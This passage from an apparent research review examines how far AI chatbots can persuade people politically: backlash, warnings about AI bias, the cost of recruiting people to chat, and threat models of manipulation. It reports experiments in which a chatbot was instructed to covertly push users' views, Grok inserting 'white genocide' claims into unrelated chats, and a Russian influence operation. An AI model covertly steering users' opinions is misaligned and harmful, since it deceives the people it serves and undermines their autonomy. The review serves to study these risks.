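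Opposing messages can undo persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed chatbots to argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The conversations increased belief, and later corrections reversed the increase. Opposing messages could help explain why campaign effects fade so quickly, since voters soon hear from the other side, while a former believer in a conspiracy theory may never hear a reply to the AI's evidence. But television advertisements and long conversations about conspiracies differ in many other ways, and people may forget a thirty-second advertisement sooner. Randomly assigning some people to hear the other side in the weeks after they are persuaded would show how much of the fading comes from opposition rather than forgetting.

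## When persuasion meets resistance or backfires

Even without an opponent, a message can meet resistance because of its content, its sender or how forceful it is. Some people don't change their views at all. Others shift away from the position the message supports, which is called backlash. Still others shift as intended but trust the sender less afterwards, so the sender's next message has less effect.

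These reactions change the returns to persuasion in different ways. The invented figures below illustrate the effects of increasing campaign pressure, assuming each unit would add two points if nobody resisted.

| Effect in points on a 0–100 agreement scale | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units | 6 units | 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody resists | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Half the audience never moves | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
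| Backlash grows with the square of the pressure | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

If half the audience never responds, every effect is half as large, but pushing harder still increases it. If backlash grows faster than persuasion, the net effect peaks (here at five units) and then falls. Lost trust weakens only later messages. If each message reduces the sender's persuasiveness by 5%, the twentieth has 38% of the first one's effect, and the combined effect of all messages, however many are sent, cannot exceed 20 times that of the first.

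### The backfire effect and its retests

The best-known evidence of backlash is in Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They showed people mock news articles and randomly assigned some of them to also read a correction of a false claim. Conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. Nyhan (2021) wrote that corrections backfired in two of the five studies, among groups already inclined to believe the claim.

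Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tried the same design on many more subjects. The journalism institute Poynter (2016) reported their first results, from 8,100 people and 36 topics. A correction backfired on only one topic, Iraqi weapons. That could be chance, though it is suspicious that it occurred on the same topic as before. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) extended the work to 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and concluded that none of the corrections triggered backfire. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

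Nyhan has largely accepted this, and argues in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* that false beliefs last for other reasons, including a steady flow of cues from political leaders and the media.

People might defend their opinions more stubbornly than the factual beliefs that corrections target. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested for backlash in policy opinions in three experiments. They defined backlash as a drop in support for a policy after people saw information in favour of it, or a rise in support after they saw information against it. They tested prior supporters and opponents of the policy separately, because most theories predict backlash among people who disagree with the message.

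Their first experiment took place about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when anger over gun control was high. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs suggesting that gun laws reduce deaths, graphs suggesting the opposite, or no graphs. Neither supporters nor opponents of gun control showed backlash. But the information barely changed attitudes in either direction, so the experiment is better evidence that people didn't change their minds than that they are open to persuasion.

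The second experiment, on the minimum wage, shifted opinion more clearly. Information in favour of an increase raised support by 0.77 scale points among opponents, 0.55 among moderates and 0.35 among supporters, after adjustment for their earlier views and other characteristics. Opponents moved at least as much as supporters, the opposite of what a backlash theory would predict.

None of this rules out backlash among some people. If 80% of opponents move five points towards a message and 20% move five points away, the average is still a three-point gain. Researchers can't observe how the same person would have answered without the message, so they can't identify the 20%. If a campaign could find and skip these people, it would gain five points among the rest.

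People also sometimes accept a fact but resist what it implies. Guess and Coppock cite experiments in which correcting a false belief about vaccines made people already averse to vaccines less willing to get one, a result that Nyhan and Reifler later reproduced. Backlash seems to occur, but not often.

### A canvass that may have lost votes

The strongest field evidence of backlash comes from Wisconsin in October 2008. *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded* (Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers, 2016) studied a liberal organization's campaign for Barack Obama among 56,000 voters whom the organization's statistical model had rated as persuadable. The organization randomly chose who would get visits, phone calls, mail or some combination. At the door, volunteers asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then gave a ten-sentence message about the economy to anyone who didn't already strongly support either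 candidate.

The visits appeared to reduce support for Obama by one to two percentage points. This loss was statistically significant in many of the analyses but not all. The researchers could rule out even a small gain with reasonable confidence.

The estimate depends on a follow-up phone survey that only 12,442 of the voters answered. The visits made people who rarely vote less likely to answer, so the canvassed and uncanvassed respondents weren't fully comparable. Anyone who looked only at the respondents would have wrongly concluded that the visits raised turnout. Bailey and colleagues tried several statistical methods to correct for this, but each relies on assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

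The size of the loss is another reason for doubt. The organization reported speaking to only 20% of the people on its canvassing list. If the visits affected only those people, a loss of one to two points across the whole list implies a loss of five to ten points among them. That would be a surprisingly large effect for ten sentences about the economy, though the leaflets canvassers left at other doors may have contributed.

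Bailey and colleagues draw possible explanations from earlier research. Many Americans consider their vote a private matter, so a stranger who asks about it may annoy them. People who care little about politics may find any political appeal off-putting. Canvassers also usually differ from the voters they visit, including by being much more interested in politics. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other.

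Kalla and Broockman's average effect for personal contact late in a campaign is close to zero. It should be clearly negative if backlash were the usual response to canvassing. But the Wisconsin result suggests that a competent-sounding script can lose votes, and a campaign may not notice unless it runs an experiment.

### Reactance and pushing harder

A visit can also provoke reactance, which is resistance to a message because it feels like pressure. According to reactance theory, people who feel that their freedom to hold an opinion is threatened want to restore that freedom, for example by rejecting the message. If more pressure provokes more reactance, a campaign could reach a point where pushing harder loses support.

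Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, measured how people feel about such pressure. They asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name a political issue that mattered to them, then described an approach from a campaign on the other side. They varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade people, and whether people would talk with a human or a chatbot.

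Stating an intention to persuade raised the perceived threat to freedom by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.79 in Britain. Using a chatbot raised it by only 0.19 points in the United States and 0.27 in Britain, but lowered people's opinion of the organization behind the chatbot by about half a point.

The researchers expected a chatbot meant to persuade to provoke a reaction worse than the two penalties added together. They found no sign of this in the United States, and in Britain the combination was less harmful than the sum on several measures. Irritation may also have diminishing returns. But participants only read a description, and nobody tried to change their minds, so the experiment doesn't show that reactance weakens persuasion.

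People can dislike a persuader and still be persuaded. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who had an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot about universal basic income rated it 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them, and 1.28 SD higher on bias, than people who had discussed autumn with one. The conversation still moved opinions by 0.36 SD. A much subtler version made users slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, so persuasive chatbots may be more likely to lose users than to fail to persuade them.

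An argumentative style might still be a mistake. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, each extra point on a 1-to-5 rating for challenging or rebutting the person was associated with 0.33 points less opinion change on a five-point scale. Hedging, in which the chatbot admitted uncertainty or trade-offs, was associated with 0.12 points less change.

Neither figure shows that the style caused the smaller change. A stubborn person could disagree more, giving the chatbot more to rebut, and also change their mind less. The association stayed the same when Chen and colleagues compared only conversations in which the same model had the same instructions. This rules out differences between models as the explanation, but not differences between the people they talked to.

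Randomized experiments give little support to the idea that a forceful style backfires. In the British experiments, a chatbot told to use techniques from parliamentary debate was more persuasive than one given the basic instruction. In the contest with expert humans, pressing people with more claims was also associated with more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of humans. Some would have switched anyway, but these figures are hard to reconcile with widespread backlash among opponents.

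A persuader can also change how much it rebuts people, or how polite it is, without changing how many claims it makes. To find out whether rebuttal itself does harm, researchers would need to randomly assign chatbots to challenge people's objections or leave them unanswered, while keeping the amount of information the same.

### What people believe about the AI

Changing what people believe about a chatbot before they talk with it has clearer effects. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed not to invent evidence, argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

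Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training material leaned towards the party they opposed. Others also read true information about the political ties of Sam Altman, who runs the company behind it. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his million-dollar gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who abandoned the belief completely dropped from 34% to 22%. The true reduction in persuasion may be somewhat larger than 28%, because some people who state a strong opinion give a milder answer the second time even if nobody has tried to persuade them. If this accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the warning removed about a third of the real effect.

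The warned participants wrote more and argued back more. Because DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the warnings at random, this is good evidence that a person's resistance can make a conversation more argumentative. That is the alternative explanation for Chen and colleagues' correlation.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that AI systems can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The warning did not mention parties. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, on housing policy and 15 other political questions, it reduced opinion change by 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference.

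The warning clearly helped, but the 48% figure is uncertain despite its narrow interval, and the warning may have removed closer to a quarter of the persuasion. The average reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people moved on average without a warning. This differs from the 48% figure because people moved much further on some subjects than on others, and the two calculations weight the subjects differently.

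Labelling a message as AI-made does little to reduce its persuasive effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying student athletes. Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the increase was almost the same whether people were told that an expert AI had written the message or told nothing about its author.

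The table compares these interventions. The last two rows are calculated by dividing the reported difference by the average change in opinion.

| What people read about the AI | Reduction in opinion change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| It can be told to persuade or manipulate | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| It favours the other party, with details about Altman | 28% | 16% to 40% |
| It favours the other party | 23% | 9% to 35% |
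| It may be biased, with no direction given | 2% | −12% to 17% |
| It wrote the message | −1% | −20% to 18% |

People seem to respond more to a reason to suspect the AI's motives than to the fact that it is an AI. The general bias warning said that developers try to make AI systems balanced but don't always succeed, which suggests honest mistakes. Orchinik and Rand's warning said that someone might be using the AI to manipulate people. But no single experiment has compared the two wordings, and the studies also used different subjects and models.

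Earlier research on labels is more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. But people can rate an argument as less persuasive and still be persuaded by it just as much. Gallegos and colleagues also described the AI as an expert, which may have made their label more reassuring than a plain one.

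People appear to be much worse at resisting false claims than suspicious sources. In the contest with expert humans, people's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. A warning may therefore make people discount accurate and inaccurate information alike. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warning protected beliefs that most economists consider wrong.

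That warning also lowered general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 SD and willingness to have another such conversation by 0.20 SD. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI. If suspicion carries over from one conversation to the next, persuasion could become harder as people learn how companies and campaigns use chatbots, even if the chatbots keep improving.

### When both sides argue

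A persuader's opponents can supply these warnings and also make their own case. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Supporters of the death penalty said they had become more supportive, and opponents said they had become more opposed. If this were typical, competing messages would drive people further apart instead of cancelling each other out.

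Guess and Coppock's third experiment used similar material with 686 people and did not find this pattern. According to the corrected figures in the article's *Errata*, each piece of evidence against the death penalty lowered support for it by 0.33 scale points among supporters and 0.04 among opponents. Each piece in favour raised support by 0.02 among supporters and 0.07 among opponents. If these effects are additive, seeing one piece of each would lower support by 0.31 points among supporters and raise it by 0.03 among opponents, moving the two groups slightly closer together.

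Evidence for and against the death penalty didn't cancel out among supporters because the evidence against it had a much larger effect on them. Dennis Chong and James Druckman reached a related conclusion in experiments on competing ways of framing an issue, published in 2007. They found that the strength of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it, and that competition changed the influence of framing without eliminating it.

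Competition can cancel most of the total effect of persuasion without reducing the return to a better message. Suppose one side's message moves people by 12 points and the other's moves them by 8 in the opposite direction. If the effects add, the first side gains 4 points. If both sides use the same 12-point chatbot, the net effect is zero, which an observer could mistake for evidence that persuasion doesn't work. If either side then improves its chatbot by one point, it still gains one point.

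Experiments with AI have mostly measured opinions after people heard from one persuader. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came closest to testing opposing persuaders when they found that later corrections reversed the beliefs a chatbot had promoted. An experiment in which each person talked with two opposing chatbots would show whether their effects cancel out in the same way or whether, for instance, the first chatbot has an advantage.

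Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access to persuasive AI would not make everyone equally influential, because the companies that build the systems could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### Whether resistance amounts to a ceiling

Resistance would create a ceiling only if it grew enough to cancel the gain from any further improvement in the message. The warnings tested so far removed only part of the effect, and seem more likely to reduce it by some percentage than to cap it. Orchinik and Rand found no significant differences between subjects in the percentage removed, but the estimates for individual subjects were too imprecise to show that the percentage was constant.

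When returns are diminishing, offsetting a reduction in persuasive effect can take many more claims. If persuasion kept rising with the logarithm of the number of claims, as it did in the contest with expert humans, offsetting a 28% reduction in AI's 12.9-point effect would take about 140 claims instead of 37. Offsetting a 48% reduction would take about 900 claims, or more than 40,000 words of conversation at the same number of words per claim.

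The evidence against a ceiling comes mostly from people whom researchers paid to finish a conversation. Participants could argue back, and some did, but the payment gave them a reason to stay. Outside an experiment, someone who feels pressured can leave the conversation.

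## How often persuasion reaches people in ordinary life

Most people never start a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. Survey experiments can't show how many would, because researchers choose the topic and pay participants for their attention.

In 1959, the psychologist Carl Hovland noted that messages changed many people's opinions in experiments, while surveys of ordinary audiences found that few people changed theirs. One of his explanations was that experiments have a captive audience, whereas people in ordinary life mostly choose messages they already agree with.

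Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared three national survey experiments on immigration and Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, with two real government announcements on the same topics. Information in the surveys increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes. The announcements had a detectable effect only on people who saw the same facts in the news, and that effect was smaller than in the surveys. An earlier paper on Medicare alone, *Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments* (2008), found that people who saw the facts in their usual news source learned about as much as survey participants did. It is therefore unclear whether exposure explains all of the gap between survey and real-world effects or only part of it.

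People who follow the news also differ from people who don't, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning registered voters in one city to a laboratory or field experiment. Velez and colleagues cite this study, along with Hovland's article, as evidence that experiments find larger effects than occur in the real world.

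### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Velez and colleagues tested whether the same is true of chatbots. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them signed up to use a chatbot they had built to resemble ChatGPT or Claude. For four weeks, participants got used to it by doing paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. They could also import their preferences from the AI they normally used. Their average trust in it rose slightly over this period, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

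The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was instructed to add a sentence or two of argument when a conversation touched on jobs, taxes, poverty or similar subjects, at most once per conversation, and not to mention UBI if no natural opening came up. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey.

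Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD (interval 0 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no measure of support for a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert effect was 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation's effect was 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). The covert effect on attitudes was statistically significant only because the researchers had chosen a one-sided test in advance, which tests only for movement in the intended direction.

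The chatbot had difficulty raising the subject of universal basic income (UBI), which came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which increased the share to 60% by the end.

There would have been even fewer opportunities to persuade people on most other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. The war in Iran came up in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

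### Why low exposure explains only part of the gap

If failing to reach people were the only problem, the people the chatbot did reach should have moved about as far as those in the open conversation. To check this, Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on the people reached by dividing the average effect by the increase in the share of people reached, as researchers do for canvassing.

People counted as reached if the chatbot had argued its assigned side to them at least once. Being in the covert group raised the share reached by 51 percentage points. This is less than the 60% who saw any mention of UBI, because some mentions didn't argue the assigned side. Dividing the covert group's average effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 SD on the people reached, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. That is about a fifth of the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD. If everyone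 reached had moved by 0.36 SD, the covert group's average effect would have been about 0.18 SD.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from effects fading over time. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight away, but a covert mention could have come weeks before the final survey. If effects halve every 23 days, as they did in the British experiments on policy, an effect from a random day in the eight weeks would on average have shrunk by about half by the end. The researchers also looked at people who had an opening for UBI within a day of the final survey. Among those the chatbot reached, the estimated effect was 0.14 SD.

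| Group | Effect on attitudes to UBI (SD) |
|---|---|
| One open conversation, measured at once | 0.36 |
| Covert persuasion, people reached who had an opening in the last day | 0.14 |
| Covert persuasion, everyone reached | 0.068 |
| Covert persuasion, everyone assigned | 0.034 |

On these figures, three factors of similar size account for the tenfold gap. The weaker message divided the effect by about 2.6, time halved it, and failing to reach people halved it again. This split is rough because the 0.14 estimate has a standard error of 0.05, and people who talked about money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else. The effect also seems to fade faster than a 23-day half-life would produce, since the estimate was already down to 0.087 SD among people reached who had an opening in the last seven days.

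A weaker effect from a covert message isn't surprising, given how little the chatbot wrote about UBI. Sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The people the chatbot argued its side to had an average of 2.7 covert conversations, so they may have read about 150 words about UBI in total. That is not far below 212, but they read them in scattered asides while thinking about something else.

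Velez and colleagues also found no dose response, which they take as further evidence that the message had little effect on those who received it. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the chatbot would get to persuade them. The third with the most predicted chances averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. Each additional SD of predicted exposure changed the effect by −0.003 SD, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038.

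The experiment was too small for this test to reveal much. The whole effect was only 0.034 SD, so if every persuasive conversation had added the same amount, each additional SD of predicted exposure would have added roughly 0.014 SD, which is well inside the interval. The weekly surveys show no sign of the effect building up, but they are also imprecise, as each week's estimate has a standard error about half as large as the final effect.

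Other results from the experiment suggest that how much persuasion reached people mattered a good deal. The chatbot argued more readily for UBI than against it, so people who opposed UBI encountered more persuasion, and more direct persuasion, than people who supported it. The covert effect was 0.057 SD among opponents and 0.022 SD among supporters. In the open conversation, where everyone heard the arguments, supporters moved more than opponents (0.42 SD versus 0.22 SD). Covert persuasion therefore had about a quarter of the open conversation's effect on opponents and a twentieth of its effect on supporters. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference between the two covert effects could be due to chance.

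In the side experiment on social media, the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its aim, but they paid people to discuss the subject. The effect was five times the covert effect on UBI, so hiding the aim doesn't prevent persuasion when the conversation is about the subject the chatbot is trying to persuade people on.

### What covert persuasion cost and how far the result extends

People noticed even these brief asides. Compared with people who used the unmodified chatbot, the covert group rated their chatbot 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on bias. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or to keep using it. But they trusted it no less and sent about as many messages. The number of messages is a poor measure of whether customers would leave, because the researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

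A more forceful chatbot would probably put off more people. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from covert conversations, generated new replies under the openly persuasive instruction, and scored the original and new replies with a model trained to predict which replies users prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher. Heavy-handed persuasion can also be easy to notice. When xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025, it quickly made the news.

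The experiment may overstate what covert persuasion would achieve in ordinary use. The researchers chose universal basic income because few people have fixed opinions on it and because it comes up naturally in talk about money. They paid people to keep chatting, and they changed the platform halfway through to create more openings for persuasion. They would expect a smaller effect on a subject like abortion or in a presidential race.

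It may also understate what a determined company could do. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained, and they did not train the model to persuade or give it slanted sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks before the persuasion began, and they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

Persuasion training alone probably wouldn't close the gap. In the British experiments, the newer version of GPT-4o was roughly 40% more persuasive than the older one, apparently because of its post-training. A gain of that size would increase the covert effect from 0.034 to about 0.05 SD. Bringing up the subject more often or at greater length could increase it further, but users would be more likely to notice.

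A company could also slant its chatbot's answers on many subjects at once. An experiment on one policy can't measure the combined effect, though Velez and colleagues point out that a broad slant would give outside auditors more chances to detect it.

### What it costs to start a conversation

A campaign without a popular chatbot of its own has to persuade people to talk to one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what that would cost. They started with two survey experiments, in which conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos made by humans. In the first, on tuition fees for illegal immigrants, both the chatbot and the video raised support by about 13 percentage points at once and about 5 points a month later. The researchers then divided the cost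 of reaching someone by the lasting effect:

cost per person persuaded = cost per person reached ÷ lasting effect on each person reached

For the video, they used the price of unskippable YouTube ads. For the chatbot, they ran two small ad campaigns on Meta's platforms, one of which offered people $1 to chat. They also priced recruiting people through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants.

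| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Unpaid chat through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chat through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid chat through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the analysis appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026 with almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75. The calculation counts each new supporter of a policy as a vote, so it understates the cost of winning elections with any of the methods.

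Chatbots appear cheaper than the video only because the researchers assumed that the video would keep 1% of its survey effect in real life and that the chatbot would keep all of it. The 1% was the lowest estimate from any of 12 experts, and the median estimate was 14%. If the video kept 14%, it would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than any of the chatbot methods.

If the chatbot and the video kept the same share of their survey effects, whatever that share was, the chatbot would cost 48 to 74 times as much per person persuaded. Assuming equal shares may be unfair to the chatbot, because people who choose to chat are probably more attentive than people waiting for a YouTube video to start. Hewitt and colleagues also estimated that effects in surveys are about 100 times as large as those of television, which is close to the 1% figure for the video. But even if 1% is right for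 the video, the chatbot is cheaper only if it keeps at least half to three-quarters of its survey effect, depending on the recruitment method. There is reason to doubt that it would, because Chen and colleagues found, when they compared transcripts, that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta.

More persuasive chatbots would lower the cost of persuading someone only modestly. In a later comparison of newer models with a campaign video on the same tuition policy, Chen and colleagues found that the chatbots had about one and a half times the video's effect. If that advantage lasted as long as the effect itself, the cost would fall from $48–$74 to about $32–$49 per person persuaded. But the conversations with newer models were more than twice as long, and people who click on an advertisement may not stay for them. Of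 the 102 people who wrote anything to the chatbot in the paid Meta campaign, 29 stopped after one message.

It is also hard to find enough people to talk to a chatbot. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked with all of them would persuade about 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, only 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would persuade 57,000, and that a month of YouTube advertising would persuade 21,000 of 42 million viewers. Under their assumptions, the two methods persuade almost the same share of the people who see an advertisement, because the chatbot has a much larger effect on those who talk to it but few people do.

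Nearly all of the chatbot's cost comes from recruitment. Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, the same as the assumed price of showing one person a video. Someone who already has an audience, such as the company behind a popular chatbot, would pay only the five cents. But that company's users mostly want to talk about something else, which was also the difficulty in the eight-week experiment.

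### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations that Americans had with Claude during one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined to include academic research and help with government services. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked whom or what to vote for. Claude classified the conversations by answering a fixed set of questions about each one.

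Political use of Claude has risen around elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations touched on politics on Election Day. More than 5% concerned elections or voting, ten times the September share. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that the share of political conversations had earlier risen by only about 20% in states that held primaries in May. It classed half a percent of American conversations as political, compared with Anthropic's figure of 5.75%, apparently because it used a much narrower definition. Of those political conversations, 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

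The share of conversations that concern elections can be much smaller than the share of people who have one. Someone who has ten conversations a week has a hundred in the ten weeks before an election. If 0.51% of all conversations concern elections and these are spread evenly among users, about 40% of people who have that many would have at least one about elections, and about 1% would ask for voting advice.

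Political conversations are unlikely to be spread evenly, though, so both figures are probably too high. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot mentioned UBI about 2.2 times per person in the covert group. Distributed at random, those mentions would have reached nearly 90% of the group, but they reached 60%. Velez and colleagues add that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

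These figures count only conversations about politics, but a chatbot can use persuasive techniques in any conversation. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations based on questions from Reddit, on subjects ranging from marketing to mental health. The five models were not told to persuade, but they used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of the human comments on the same questions. The most common technique was giving a logical argument. By that standard, exposure to AI persuasion is almost universal, but the study had no real users and did not measure opinions. The unmodified chatbot in the eight-week experiment presumably also gave reasons, so the 0.034 SD is the effect of adding deliberate persuasion in one direction.

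Campaigns can try to influence what popular chatbots tell people who ask, which is cheaper than inviting voters to talk to a campaign's own chatbot. Velez and colleagues point to a *New York Times* report from July 2026 about politicians attempting this, and suggest that slanted sources could have larger effects than the restrained instruction used in their study. A campaign that succeeded would reach voters when they wanted information, but it could not control how the chatbot used its material, and the chatbot might cite the opponent's material in the same answer.

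### Whether reach matters more than persuasiveness

Velez and colleagues conclude that assessments of AI persuasion should measure both how often persuasive content reaches people and how well it persuades the people it reaches. Some people go further and argue that differences in exposure matter more than differences in persuasiveness. Because the total effect is exposure multiplied by persuasiveness, this argument requires that exposure varies more or has more room to grow.

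For campaigns trying to attract people to a chatbot, participation clearly matters more than persuasiveness. The AI in the contest with expert humans was 2.7 times as persuasive as random online workers, and the newer chatbots had 1.5 times the effect of a campaign video. Participation varies much more, from nearly everyone in a survey experiment to fewer than one in a hundred of those who see an advertisement for the chatbot. Persuasiveness also has less room to grow. If people start at an average of 40 on a 100-point scale, even a perfect persuader could move them only 60 points, less than five times the 12.9 that AI achieved. Raising participation from 1% to 10% would do more, because ten times as many people would have the conversation.

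The argument is weaker for a company with an established chatbot. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot argued its side to about half the covert group, so reaching everyone would at most have doubled the effect. Persuading the people it did reach as well as the open conversation did would have multiplied the effect by about five. A 54-word aside could reasonably count as low exposure too, since people received only a fraction of the argument. But exposure then depends on how much the chatbot argues, and a chatbot that argues more is also more persuasive.

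The argument is also weaker for elections that few people follow, where exposure and persuasiveness may both be unusually high. According to Anthropic, users wanted help comparing or choosing between options far more often when they asked about electing a judge or voting on a ballot measure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Democratic voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican out of the final round of the mayoral election. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. People who ask for this kind of help have already raised the subject, so a persuader wouldn't need to steer the conversation towards politics. They may also know little about the candidates, and Broockman and Kalla's experiments suggest that this is when voters are easiest to persuade. The eight-week experiment can't show how large the effect would be, because its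 chatbot had to bring up a policy that users hadn't asked about.

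## What a ceiling would mean for the threat of AI manipulation

How much a ceiling on persuasiveness would protect people depends on who is using the AI and what they want from it. The table lists five threat models, which are specific accounts of who could do harm, by what means, to whom and how much. They differ in which term of the earlier formula limits the harm: how many people the AI reaches, how far it moves them, or how much of the effect lasts.

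| Threat model | Main limit at present | What a ceiling on the effect per person would change |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign or foreign government tries to swing an election | Reach: few voters start a conversation | It caps the gain from each voter reached, but not the number reached |
| A company quietly steers its chatbot's users | Reach: few natural openings, and little said in each | Little, unless users ask for advice on the subject |
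| Small groups produce cheap propaganda | Reach: finding an audience | Almost nothing, because they rely on volume |
| A trusted companion influences someone over years | Persistence: how far effects last and add up | It caps each conversation, but not necessarily the total |
| A persuader targets a few people with power or access | Effect on each target | It directly lowers the chance of success |

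### When reach matters more than persuasiveness

A ceiling would do little to limit mass influence on an election. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot moves the people it talks to by 10 points on a 0 to 100 agreement scale, and 40% of that effect, or 4 points, lasts until election day.

| Invented case | Effect on people reached | Voters reached | Average effect among all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
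| Starting point | 10 points | 1% | 0.04 points |
| Twice the effect | 20 points | 1% | 0.08 points |
| Twenty times the reach | 10 points | 20% | 0.8 points |

Reach can grow far more than the effect can. A ceiling at 10 points would rule out the second row of the table but not the third.

Campaigns are already looking for ways to reach more people. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns experimented with AI text messaging before the midterms, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Text messages reach people who would never click on a chatbot ad, though many recipients will ignore them.

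Propaganda made cheaply with AI has the same difficulty finding an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described ChatGPT accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its website carried copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that portrayed Russia favorably. The operators put great effort into the disguise, but OpenAI found that they had apparently reached only small audiences. A more persuasive model would have done little to help them, because so few people saw their material.

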